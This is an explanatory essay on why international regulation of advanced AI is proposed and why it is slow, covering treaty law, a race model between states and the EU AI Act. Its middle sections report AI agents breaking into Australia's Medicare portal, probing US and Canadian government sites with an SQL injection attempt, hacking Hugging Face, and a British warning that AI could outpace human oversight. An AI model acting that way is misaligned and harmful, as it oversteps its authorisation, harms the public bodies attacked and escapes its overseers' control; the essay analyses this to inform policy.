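# International regulation of advanced AI: why it is called for and why progress is slow

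## What is an international regulatory mechanism for AI, and who called for one?

An international regulatory mechanism for artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement between states that sets rules for AI, checks whether governments and companies keep them, or responds when they don't. Most proposals concern advanced AI, also called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and those about to be built. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher affiliated with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, made a brief early case for such a mechanism in the New York Times on 31 March 2023. "We need a regulatory system that is international," he said, as quoted by the center. He added that he did not see existing government institutions coping fast enough.

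OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, about two weeks before. Ovadya had served on its "red team", experts who attack a product before release to find its faults. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023), an interview from two days before the Times article, he argued that such testing mainly protects the product, while GPT-4 could also damage things outside it, such as trust and public institutions. He saw no economic incentive for companies to slow down. He wanted tools to help society withstand the effects, and he wanted representative samples of the public to make decisions, an idea he has since pursued as founder of the AI & Democracy Foundation. Fortune (2023) reported that on 29 March a group of AI researchers and industry figures urged companies to pause training of the latest systems, and governments to impose a moratorium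 if companies would not.

Ovadya claims both that the rules must cross borders and that present institutions are too slow. A person could accept only one of these claims, for example by trusting the United Nations to write international rules in time, or by believing that good national laws would be enough despite slow governments. Acting on both is harder because agreement among many states usually takes longer than a law in one of them, so it would require something wider than national law and faster than ordinary diplomacy.

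### What a mechanism could do

"Regulation" covers several jobs that have little in common. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, who included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, published an early list of these jobs in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The list separates spreading knowledge and technology from making and enforcing rules. The table below loosely follows this list and gives each job a familiar counterpart in another field.

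| Function | What it would mean for AI | Example from another field |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific agreement | Experts from many countries report on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews climate research for governments |
| Setting standards | Developers everywhere work to the same safety rules and tests | The International Civil Aviation Organization sets the passport format that border machines read |
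| Certifying | A body confirms that a system, a company or a country meets the standard | The World Health Organization assesses vaccines, and UN agencies buy from its approved list |
| Inspecting | Outsiders examine models, records or data centres | Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nuclear plants divert no material to weapons |
| Sanctioning | States impose a cost on whoever breaks the rules | The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks grow wary of dealing with them |
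| Sharing benefits | Poorer countries gain access to AI systems and the training to use them | Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps poorer countries pay for childhood vaccines |

These jobs require very different things from a state. A scientific panel needs experts, money and some independence. Inspectors need access to buildings that hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", but they did not rule it out, because rival powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

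The less intrusive jobs also have problems. A scientific panel on advanced AI would have had little research to summarise in 2023, and governments might have fought over its conclusions. Standards can go out of date before anyone applies them. Sharing the technology widely is awkward because the same general-purpose system can help people find both drugs and poisons. Ho and colleagues also listed jobs that the table leaves out. States could research AI safety together, as they do particle physics at CERN near Geneva, or build advanced systems jointly. They could also control the inputs to AI. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already doing this in part through export controls, which are national rules on which countries may buy AI chips and the machines that make them.

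The Carnegie Endowment (2024) divided the list differently, sorting the proposals of the time into four groups, including one each for scientific knowledge, common norms and access to the benefits. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" may want quite different organisations, because the IAEA itself does more than one job. It inspects nuclear sites and also keeps a bank of nuclear fuel for countries that need a supply, so advocates of inspections and advocates of shared access can both cite it as a model.

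### Binding agreements and voluntary commitments

Any of these jobs can be done through binding agreements or voluntary commitments. A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates legal duties for the states that ratify it. A voluntary commitment is a promise published by a state or company that creates no legal duties.

The name on the cover does not settle which is which. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, a document counts as a treaty if it meets four conditions:

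- The parties intended to create legal rights and duties.
- The parties are states, or international organisations with the power to make treaties.
- International law governs the document.
- The document is in writing.

Governments often call a document a "declaration" to signal that it only states aspirations, as with the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. But the 1984 Joint Declaration, in which Britain and China settled the future of Hong Kong, is a binding treaty.

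The verbs in an international document are a better guide to whether it is legally binding than its title. The US State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* advises American negotiators who want to avoid legal duties to use "should" or "intend to" instead of "shall", "agree" and "undertake", and "participants" instead of "parties". But the department's lawyers ultimately look at what the two sides meant, and they have treated some memoranda of understanding as binding agreements, though the form sounds informal. Reading this way also helps with statements from AI summits, where a sentence may sound firm but contain no "shall".

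International documents without legal force can still carry "significant moral or political weight", according to State Department guidance, and governments can often conclude them quickly because they need no ratification. Companies also make non-binding commitments. In July 2023, executives of seven technology companies made a voluntary commitment at the White House to address the risks of AI. Days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023) reported that the forum planned an advisory board and a public library of good practice, but had not yet set concrete targets by which anyone could judge it.

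A binding treaty can lack any means of enforcement, with no inspector to check compliance and no penalty for violations. States that want these have to write them into the text, and they may find a duty easier to accept without inspections. A voluntary scheme can also include serious outside checks if participants give inspectors access.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Negotiators first agree on the text of a treaty and formally adopt it. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present, unless the same majority chooses another rule. If a treaty is negotiated inside an international organisation, that organisation's representative body usually votes on it.

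Governments then sign the treaty. If it requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to its terms. A signature shows that the state is willing to continue and obliges it only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to be bound by the whole treaty when it ratifies, formally declaring that it accepts the obligations. The delay between signing and ratifying is deliberate, because it gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires, as the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains. A state that never signed can often join later by "accession", which has the same legal effect as ratification.

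Most treaties with many parties enter into force only after a fixed number of states have consented. Some also set a waiting period or require the consent of particular states. Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that consented to it. A treaty on advanced AI could in principle enter into force without binding any country where companies build such systems, unless its drafters made those countries' consent a condition. States may also attach reservations, which exempt them from particular provisions, as long as the treaty allows this and the exemption does not defeat its purpose.

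The process can be very slow. States concluded the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which is the source of most of these rules, in 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A 1986 companion treaty, which covers agreements with international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

States can sometimes make treaties more quickly. Two governments can agree that a routine treaty between them will bind them as soon as they sign it. A larger group can start with a framework convention, which sets aims and a procedure for decisions, and leave the detailed duties to later protocols. For example, states adopted a framework convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and, two years later, the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-destroying chemicals. The UN Treaty Collection describes protocols of this kind as a way to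 simplify and speed up treaty-making.

### How the call spread

Others put forward designs within weeks of Ovadya's remark. In April 2023, Rumman Chowdhury, a responsible AI specialist also at Harvard, called in WIRED magazine for a global body to govern generative AI, which produces text and images. The Berkman Klein Center quoted her argument that no single government, company, university or civil society group could handle the social, economic and political disruptions.

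Chowdhury explained the design to Marketplace that August. Her two models were the IAEA and the Oversight Board, a panel of about twenty people that reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook, on what users may post. She liked that the board's members get their pay from a trust Meta does not control, earn enough to treat the work as a job, and make enforceable decisions. She thought the world already had enough advisory bodies. She also doubted that AI companies could write their own rules, and compared the idea to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change.

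Chowdhury's two models, Meta's Oversight Board and the IAEA, get their authority from different sources. The Oversight Board can overrule Meta because Meta agreed to this, while the IAEA gets its powers from states, through its founding statute and the agreements they sign with it. A global body for AI would need either the consent of every important developer or the backing of the governments that have authority over them. Chowdhury's proposal called for governments, companies and civil society to work together, but did not specify which of them would give the body power to enforce its decisions.

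Support also came from industry. Also in April, according to The Decoder, the head of Google called for global rules, and the researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel proposed an international AI agency backed by governments, large technology companies and nonprofits. Marcus and Reuel complained that countries had passed 37 regulations mentioning AI in a year with little coordination. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for national and international regulation, including licences that a regulator could revoke, according to *AI #12*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter. In July, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called in the Security Council for a new UN body to deal with the threats from AI.

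Peter Kirchschläger, an ethicist at the University of Lucerne, has called for the most ambitious version. In *AI Needs UN Oversight*, an April 2024 article in Project Syndicate, he asked the United Nations to set up an International Data-Based Systems Agency. He prefers "data-based systems" to "artificial intelligence" because, he argues, the machines process data and are not intelligent. Kirchschläger also uses the IAEA as a model, but his agency would help decide which AI products may go on the market. The IAEA has no comparable power over nuclear reactors, which national regulators license.

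*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), the appeal with the best-known names, was more cautious about global institutions. It called for "national institutions and international governance" to enforce standards against recklessness and misuse. Its 25 authors included winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and academics from the United States, China and Europe. *Science* published it on 20 May 2024, the day before governments met in Seoul for the second AI safety summit. The University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* described it as the first time such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for governments in this area.

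Most of those priorities are for national governments. Bengio and colleagues wanted expert regulators with far more money, and developers who must show in advance that their systems keep risks within acceptable limits. They wanted strict requirements to take effect automatically once AI reaches set capability levels, and to relax if progress slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. They wrote little about international measures, except that national institutions need the means to facilitate agreements and partnerships to deal with races between countries. The paper is good evidence that leading scientists thought existing rules inadequate, but much weaker evidence of support for any particular global agency, since it did not propose one.

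People still propose more modest versions of the idea. An article from the National University of Singapore argues for an international agency that a coalition of committed states could start, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis".

The systems have changed a great deal in the meantime. GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models could finish tasks that take an expert about a working week. The figure comes from the latest measurements by the evaluation group METR, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The length of task that the best models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would double more than six times in the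 two years a treaty might take to go from first draft to entry into force, so the treaty would apply to much more capable systems than the ones its negotiators knew.

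## Why might national rules not be enough?

National rules are usually quicker to make than international ones, so anyone who wants international rules for advanced AI has to explain why national rules would fall short. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) gave an early and fairly full explanation in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They argued that harm from AI crosses borders, that separate national laws would leave some countries with weak rules, that competition pushes firms and states to take greater risks, and that every country has a stake in the outcome while many have no say. These claims are independent. Someone could accept that harm crosses borders, for example, and still think that American law is the best way to prevent it.

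### Harm that crosses borders

Once a developer offers a model over the internet, people in most countries can use it. If the developer publishes the model itself, anyone can download a copy and run it, which takes far less computing power than building it did. Dangerous abilities can therefore reach many countries that could not have produced them. Trager and colleagues gave the example of a pathogen designed with AI in one country and released in another. They also mentioned propaganda, fraudulent emails, and the possibility of thieves copying a model its owner kept private.

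Some incidents in 2026 were of a type not on this list, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) acted in ways their developers had not intended. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, a commentary critical of the AI companies, reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

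The American cases were milder than some descriptions of them. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken publicly available information from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to nonpublic information and no changes to SEC systems. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) calls the access unauthorised but reports the agencies' view that it exposed no private data.

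Transluce, an independent research lab, looked for traces of such agents in public web records. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu et al., 2026) describes two crude hacking attempts that failed, one against a US Department of Education site and one against Library and Archives Canada. In the American case, the agents tried an SQL injection, which sends database commands to a website in the hope that it will run them. Agents also probed many other government sites, and some of the requests went through a Portuguese web archive. The researchers found no case in which an agent reached information that was not already public, and they could not clearly attribute all of the activity to OpenAI. In October, Anthropic reported that some of its own agents had exploited flaws in government websites (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026, *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is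 Precise Guardrails*).

Much less is known about the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department took online services down on 26 November as a precaution, and payments continued. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, points out that Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or had carried out the attack itself. In its written statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office said only that the evidence "suggested" AI tools. The government has named neither a suspect nor the agency that made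 the assessment. It is therefore unknown whether the attack came from abroad, so it is not a proven case of cross-border harm from AI.

The Australian case is better evidence, although even there national law could have helped. OpenAI is an American company, so if the United States had required developers to watch their agents closely during testing, and enforced this, the rule would have protected Australians as well as Americans. But Congress answers to American voters, and has less reason to require safety measures when most of the benefit goes to foreigners. National governments are bad at dealing with externalities, or costs that fall on outsiders, when those outsiders live abroad.

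Two governments can sometimes settle a dispute over cross-border harm without a global body. When fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms in Washington State, Canada and the United States set up a tribunal. By 1941 it had ordered Canada to pay compensation and the smelter to limit its fumes. The source of the fumes was known, but victims of a cyberattack often don't know who launched it, and compensation is of little use after a catastrophe.

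States may find it easier to agree on a duty to warn than on a duty to prevent. In April 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl reactor accident until Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. A convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was in force by October. If there had been a similar rule for AI, and companies had been required to tell their own governments, Australia could have heard about the Medicare intrusion in August.

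### Moving to a country with weaker rules

Shipowners often register their vessels in Liberia, Panama or the Marshall Islands, wherever they live, partly because the terms suit them. AI developers might similarly move to a country without a safety law if their own country's law is expensive to follow, and legislators who fear this might not pass such a law at all. Trager and colleagues predicted that country-by-country regulation would leave some places with inadequate rules.

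How easily a developer could move to another country depends on what it has to move. A company can change its legal seat with some paperwork. Researchers are harder to move, and a large data centre is harder still, because it needs a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialised chips. Few suppliers provide those chips, and the United States already restricts where they can be sent. A finished model, however, is a set of files that a company can copy to another country in hours.

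Whether a company can escape a law by moving also depends on what the law regulates. If the law covers every model on sale in a country, a company that moves its headquarters abroad must still comply or give up its customers there. The European Union's AI Act works this way. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Leaving would have meant losing revenue from that market. A company can more easily escape a law on how models are trained and tested by moving to a country without one, unless the old country makes sales depend on how the company built the model.

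It is hard to find a leading developer that has moved its main research abroad to avoid a safety law. This is weak evidence against the argument that developers will relocate, since few countries have had a law strict enough to be worth leaving. Fear of losing the industry can also lead legislators to weaken a bill or not write one at all, and these effects are hard to measure.

The same problem comes up inside the United States, where companies can choose between states. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory federal safety standards and independent audits. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also asked Congress to let states set stricter rules. A shared minimum like this removes most of what a company would gain by moving, without making every law identical. Countries would have to agree on such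 a minimum, because no legislature above them can impose one.

### Rivalry between two states

A government may also avoid strict rules because it fears a rival will get ahead. A simple game between two states shows when this fear makes an agreement necessary and what kind of agreement is needed.

Two states each choose to develop AI either carefully or fast. If both are careful, each gains 50 points. If only one goes fast, it gains 60 and the careful state gains 10. If both go fast, neither gets a lead and each gains 50. Going fast can also cause a disaster, which takes C points from each state, no matter which of them caused it. The chance of disaster is zero if both are careful, 10% if one is fast and 25% if both are. A state's expected result is its gain minus the chance of disaster multiplied by C. The numbers are invented to show how the best choice changes as C grows.

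| | Both careful | One fast, one careful | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0 | 10% | 25% |
| Gain before risk | 50 each | fast 60, careful 10 | 50 each |
| Expected result if C = 50 | 50 each | fast 55, careful 5 | 37.5 each |
| Expected result if C = 200 | 50 each | fast 40, careful −10 | 0 each |
| Expected result if C = 400 | 50 each | fast 20, careful −30 | −50 each |

When C is 50, going fast is better whatever the rival does. Against a careful rival it gives 55 instead of 50, and against a fast rival it gives 37.5 instead of 5. Both states therefore go fast and get 37.5, although both would have got 50 if they had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a worse result for both. A promise to be careful would not hold, because each state gains by breaking it, so some penalty is needed. A penalty of more than 5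 points for going fast would keep a state careful as long as its rival was careful too, but it would have to be more than 32.5 points to keep the state careful against a fast rival.

When C is 200, a state does best by copying its rival. Care is better against a careful rival (50 instead of 40), but worse against a fast one (−10 instead of 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Neither state gains by cheating a careful partner, but each loses by being careful alone, so a state should be careful only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to be careful too. An agreement here needs inspections and openness more than penalties.

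When C is 400, a state does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. It gets 50 instead of 20 against a careful rival, and −30 instead of −50 against a fast one. A state that believes this will hold back without a treaty.

Against a careful rival, going fast is better if 60 − 0.1C is more than 50, which means C is below 100. Against a fast rival, it is better if 50 − 0.25C is more than 10 − 0.1C, which means C is below about 267. Between these two turning points, the states are in an assurance game, and as the danger grows, a state can choose to be careful with less confidence that its rival will be too. At C = 150, it should be careful only if it puts the chance that its rival is careful above about 78%. At C = 250, about 14% is enough.

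Each state acts on its own estimate of C, the harm a disaster would do, so it matters whether the two agree. Suppose one state puts C at 50 and the other at 200. The less worried state goes fast, and the more worried state, expecting this, goes fast too. If the more worried state instead puts C at 400, it stays careful alone, gives up the lead, and still faces a 10% chance of disaster. Shared evidence about the danger can therefore reduce the need for penalties. But the evidence has to come from a source both states trust, because each benefits when its rival is careful and so has a reason to exaggerate the danger when talking to that rival.

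The model leaves out a good deal:

- The states choose only once. In a repeated game, each could punish the other later for going fast, which can sustain care even in a prisoner's dilemma. This helps less if the first to build a very powerful system gains a permanent lead.
- Both states know the chances of disaster. In reality these are as disputed as the cost.
- Speed has no value except as a lead over the rival. If faster progress brought new medicines sooner, two fast states would gain more than two careful ones before counting the risk.
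- Each state is a single player, although companies make most of the decisions about AI development.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are rivals, and all of them are American. Görgen, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI employees warned managers that new models were inadequately monitored during testing, months before the company's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Managers answered that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. If that pressure came from other American companies, an American law binding all of them could relieve it without a treaty. But the race between countries requires an agreement between states. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority.

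It is hard to tell from AI companies' calls for an industry slowdown, which OpenAI supports, whether the companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. A company in either situation would want everyone to slow down, but it would keep to the agreement only in an assurance game.

### The British institute's warning

In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried to give governments some shared evidence about the danger of advanced AI. Its directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" about this.

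Their reasoning starts from the fact that AI developers now use their existing models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains how this could become a loop in which better AI does more of the research and so produces better AI. Researchers call the loop recursive self-improvement if it no longer needs people at any step. In the letter, de Zoete and Burnikell cited Anthropic, which reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes their concern that development could speed up and pass to AI systems while the ability to monitor those systems weakens.

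They also wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend. Current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to the passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The firmest evidence concerns hacking. The institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself, and had found that it doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Officials also recorded more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Unlike these figures,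 the prediction about losing control is a judgement about systems that nobody has built yet, and according to the institute's primer, progress could slow down as well as speed up.

The letter gives reason to think that a disaster is more likely, or would be worse, than governments had assumed, but it does not show that national rules would fail to prevent one. If American regulators could keep American developers under control, they would reduce the danger for Britain too. The letter affects the case for international rules mostly indirectly, by changing what other governments believe. Burnham seems to have understood this, since he offered other countries the institute's expertise and also proposed a compact on AI for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies.

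Beliefs about the risks of AI still differ widely. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* quotes Darren Jones, a former British minister who wants a treaty on superintelligence, describing a debate that ranges from the end of humanity to "marketing hype". In the terms of the game, governments have not agreed on C, and some may be playing a different game from the others.

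### States that bear the risk without a say

The game has only two players, but a disaster could also harm other countries. Suppose that C is 50 and both players go fast. If a hundred other states would also lose 50 each in a disaster, their combined expected loss is 25% of 5,000, or 1,250 points. This loss doesn't affect the two players' choices, because each compares only its own gains and losses. The hundred states might also gain from AI, and a fair account would include those gains, but they would have no say over either the gains or the losses.

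Australia was in this position in the Medicare case. Its parliament could not set rules for how a California company tested its agents, and its government depended on that company to report an intrusion. Görgen makes a wider complaint on behalf of the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In September, company executives and Trump signed commitments at the White House that gave no public authority a role in receiving reports. Leading companies were also planning their own standards body. The countries of the Global South were absent from both discussions.

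Another fear is losing access to foreign models. As Burnham was about to take office, the Trump administration decided to cut off access to Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, describes a "major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. Businesses and public services that build on a foreign model can lose it through a decision their government had no part in. Safety rules alone would not prevent this, because it can happen even if the model is safe.

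Britain has more influence than most other countries that lack an independent frontier AI industry. Burnham spoke to the head of Anthropic and the chair of Google DeepMind on the Saturday before he addressed parliament. Few prime ministers could arrange that, and even Burnham had no right to insist on it.

The fairness argument is a strong case for giving more countries a voice, but a weaker one for any particular institution. A body that gave every state a veto would be fair in one sense, but might never agree on a rule that protects them. An agreement between only the United States and China might protect everybody while giving other countries no more say than before. National governments can also do some things themselves, such as strengthening their own computer systems, choosing which AI products public bodies may use, and prosecuting people who commit crimes with AI on their territory.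 Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that the recent AI-assisted attacks did not rely on new kinds of weakness, so basic precautions would still help.

### The case for relying on national rules

Only a few countries host companies that can build the most advanced AI. Most of these companies are in the United States and China, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Good laws in two or three countries could cover most of the risk from new models, and governments could pass and amend them without waiting for other countries. Many people who want stricter rules look to national law first. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, wants Britain to keep the governing party's 2024 promise of binding rules for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models. Dhar and Sedoc propose national legislation and monitoring by the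 companies themselves.

This objection works well against the claim that nearly 200 countries must sign before anything useful can happen, but less well against the case for an agreement among the countries that matter most. Even if the two states in the game were the only two with an AI industry, they would still have reason to race. They would therefore still need an agreement, though one is easier to reach when few countries host the industry.

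Relying on host countries also assumes that they will act. The US counterpart of Britain's institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News, although the United States has far more to oversee. The number of host countries could also grow. Trager and colleagues noted in 2023 that knowledge of how to build frontier systems was already spreading. National law could therefore be enough for some years and later become inadequate.

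A further objection is that the rules of large markets spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", after the city where the European Union makes many of its laws. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to follow the rules of its strictest major market everywhere than to make several versions of its product. For example, when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to its consumer customers worldwide. If AI developers did the same with European safety rules, people in other countries would gain protection without a treaty.

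But companies do not always respond in this way. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new Llama models from the EU, citing uncertainty about European regulation, and released them elsewhere. Exported rules are also easier to apply to products on sale than to work inside a company. Altman described OpenAI's review of its agents as covering their use of the internet "during training and evaluation", which happens before customers have a model to buy. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, much of that work will also happen before any sale. European regulators could require evidence about it before allowing a model onto their market, but they would have to rely on records from laboratories in other countries. Countries such as Kenya and Australia would also have no more influence over European rules than over American ones.

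Early global rules might also lock in mistakes. Regulators often have to choose a measurable stand-in for danger, and the stand-in can go out of date. In October 2023 an American executive order required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a measure of computing work. Developers then found that they could make models much more capable by letting them work longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty with the same threshold could have been much harder to change. Separate national laws let countries try different rules and copy those that work. The British institute's letter supports this objection as well, because if nobody knows which safety techniques will be adequate, a global standard cannot sensibly prescribe one.

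Supporters of international rules can reply that some duties depend less on settled science. A duty to report serious incidents, or to let independent experts test a model, would be useful under most theories of what could go wrong, and the results would help regulators write better rules later. Drafters can also make technical details easier to change than the treaty itself. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, for example, can vote to tighten its limits on chemicals it already covers, without a new round of ratification. This makes a mistake less harmful if enough states will vote to correct it.

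The objection about power is harder to answer. A body that could decide who may build advanced AI would control something of enormous value, so governments or companies would try to gain control of the body. Those already leading in AI might use safety rules to keep newcomers out. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states, and other countries have long complained about this privilege. Trager and colleagues, who support an international organisation, warned that states might use it for political ends or use its monitoring to obtain companies' secrets.

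Leaving AI to national rules concentrates power too. One government was able to cut off access to Fable, and a few American companies are drafting standards that could affect people everywhere. An international body would be more dangerous than national rules if it could license or forbid development and states had no effective way to challenge its decisions. It would be much less dangerous if it could only collect incident reports and publish test results, but it would then have less power to stop an AI race.

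## What do existing international arrangements require?

In early December 2026, the European Commission was the only international body that could fine a company over an advanced AI model. Many other arrangements apply to AI, but most depend on governments and developers keeping their word. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen of them and cited an inventory of more than a hundred. Political scientists call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping bodies on one subject with none in overall charge. A company can fall under several at once. OpenAI, for instance, must obey European law when it sells in Europe, has signed a voluntary code accompanying that law, and made further promises at a summit in Seoul.

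### European law that applies outside Europe

The EU's AI Act has more legal force than any of the other arrangements. It applies directly in all 27 member states, without each having to pass its own version. Under *Article 2*, it covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is located. It also covers foreign providers that sell nothing in the EU if people there use their systems' output. The Next Web reports that providers of general-purpose models from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, so that regulators have a contact.

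The EU AI Act's most important rules for advanced AI are those on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the material it used for training. Providers of the most capable models, those that pose "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these dangers. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American order that Trump revoked.

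For the first year nobody could enforce these duties. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, gained the power to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order a company to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company that turns over €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. That is a significant penalty, but perhaps too small to deter a company that believes it is about to beat its competitors.

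A voluntary code of practice accompanies these rules. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, but the duties that the code explains are mandatory, so companies that stay out must show in some other way that they meet them. This makes the code stronger than most voluntary commitments, although Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, considers it highly contested and vulnerable to geopolitical pressure.

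The act has two large gaps. It does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model or system goes on the market, although "testing in real world conditions" remains covered. The second gap matters for cases like the Medicare intrusion. If an agent under test broke into a European health service, lawyers could dispute whether the testing exemption still applied once the agent was operating on the public internet.

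### Why Europe postponed part of its law

In July 2026 the EU delayed the act's rules on "high-risk" systems, six days before many of them were due to apply. High-risk systems are those with particular sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit, education and policing, and most are nowhere near the frontier of AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products such as toys and medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) puts these delays at sixteen and twelve months respectively. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models and for the AI Office's new powers did not change.

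The delay was partly a political choice, since the EU wanted lighter rules for business, but the EU was also not ready. Diplo's *The gap between AI rules and AI reality* (2026) describes three missed deadlines: two standards bodies did not finish the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, many member states did not name their enforcement authorities in time, and the Commission was late with guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Without the standards, companies would have had to comply with no agreed way of proving it.

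The EU has a parliament, courts, a budget and decades of practice in regulating products, and it still couldn't finish the technical groundwork in two years. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to do something similar worldwide. It is a little less discouraging for advanced AI, because the rules for general-purpose models apply to a few dozen companies at most and came into force on schedule.

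European law has also spread less than its supporters hoped. Chatham House finds that the "Brussels effect" has yet to appear in AI, and that many countries that might have copied the act have chosen lighter rules or deals with the United States or China instead. If a foreign government does neither, its citizens get whatever protection results from companies' efforts to satisfy the AI Office.

### Duties that states already have

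International law applies to AI even where no treaty mentions it. Harold Koh, who was the US State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, and Beatrice Walton argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

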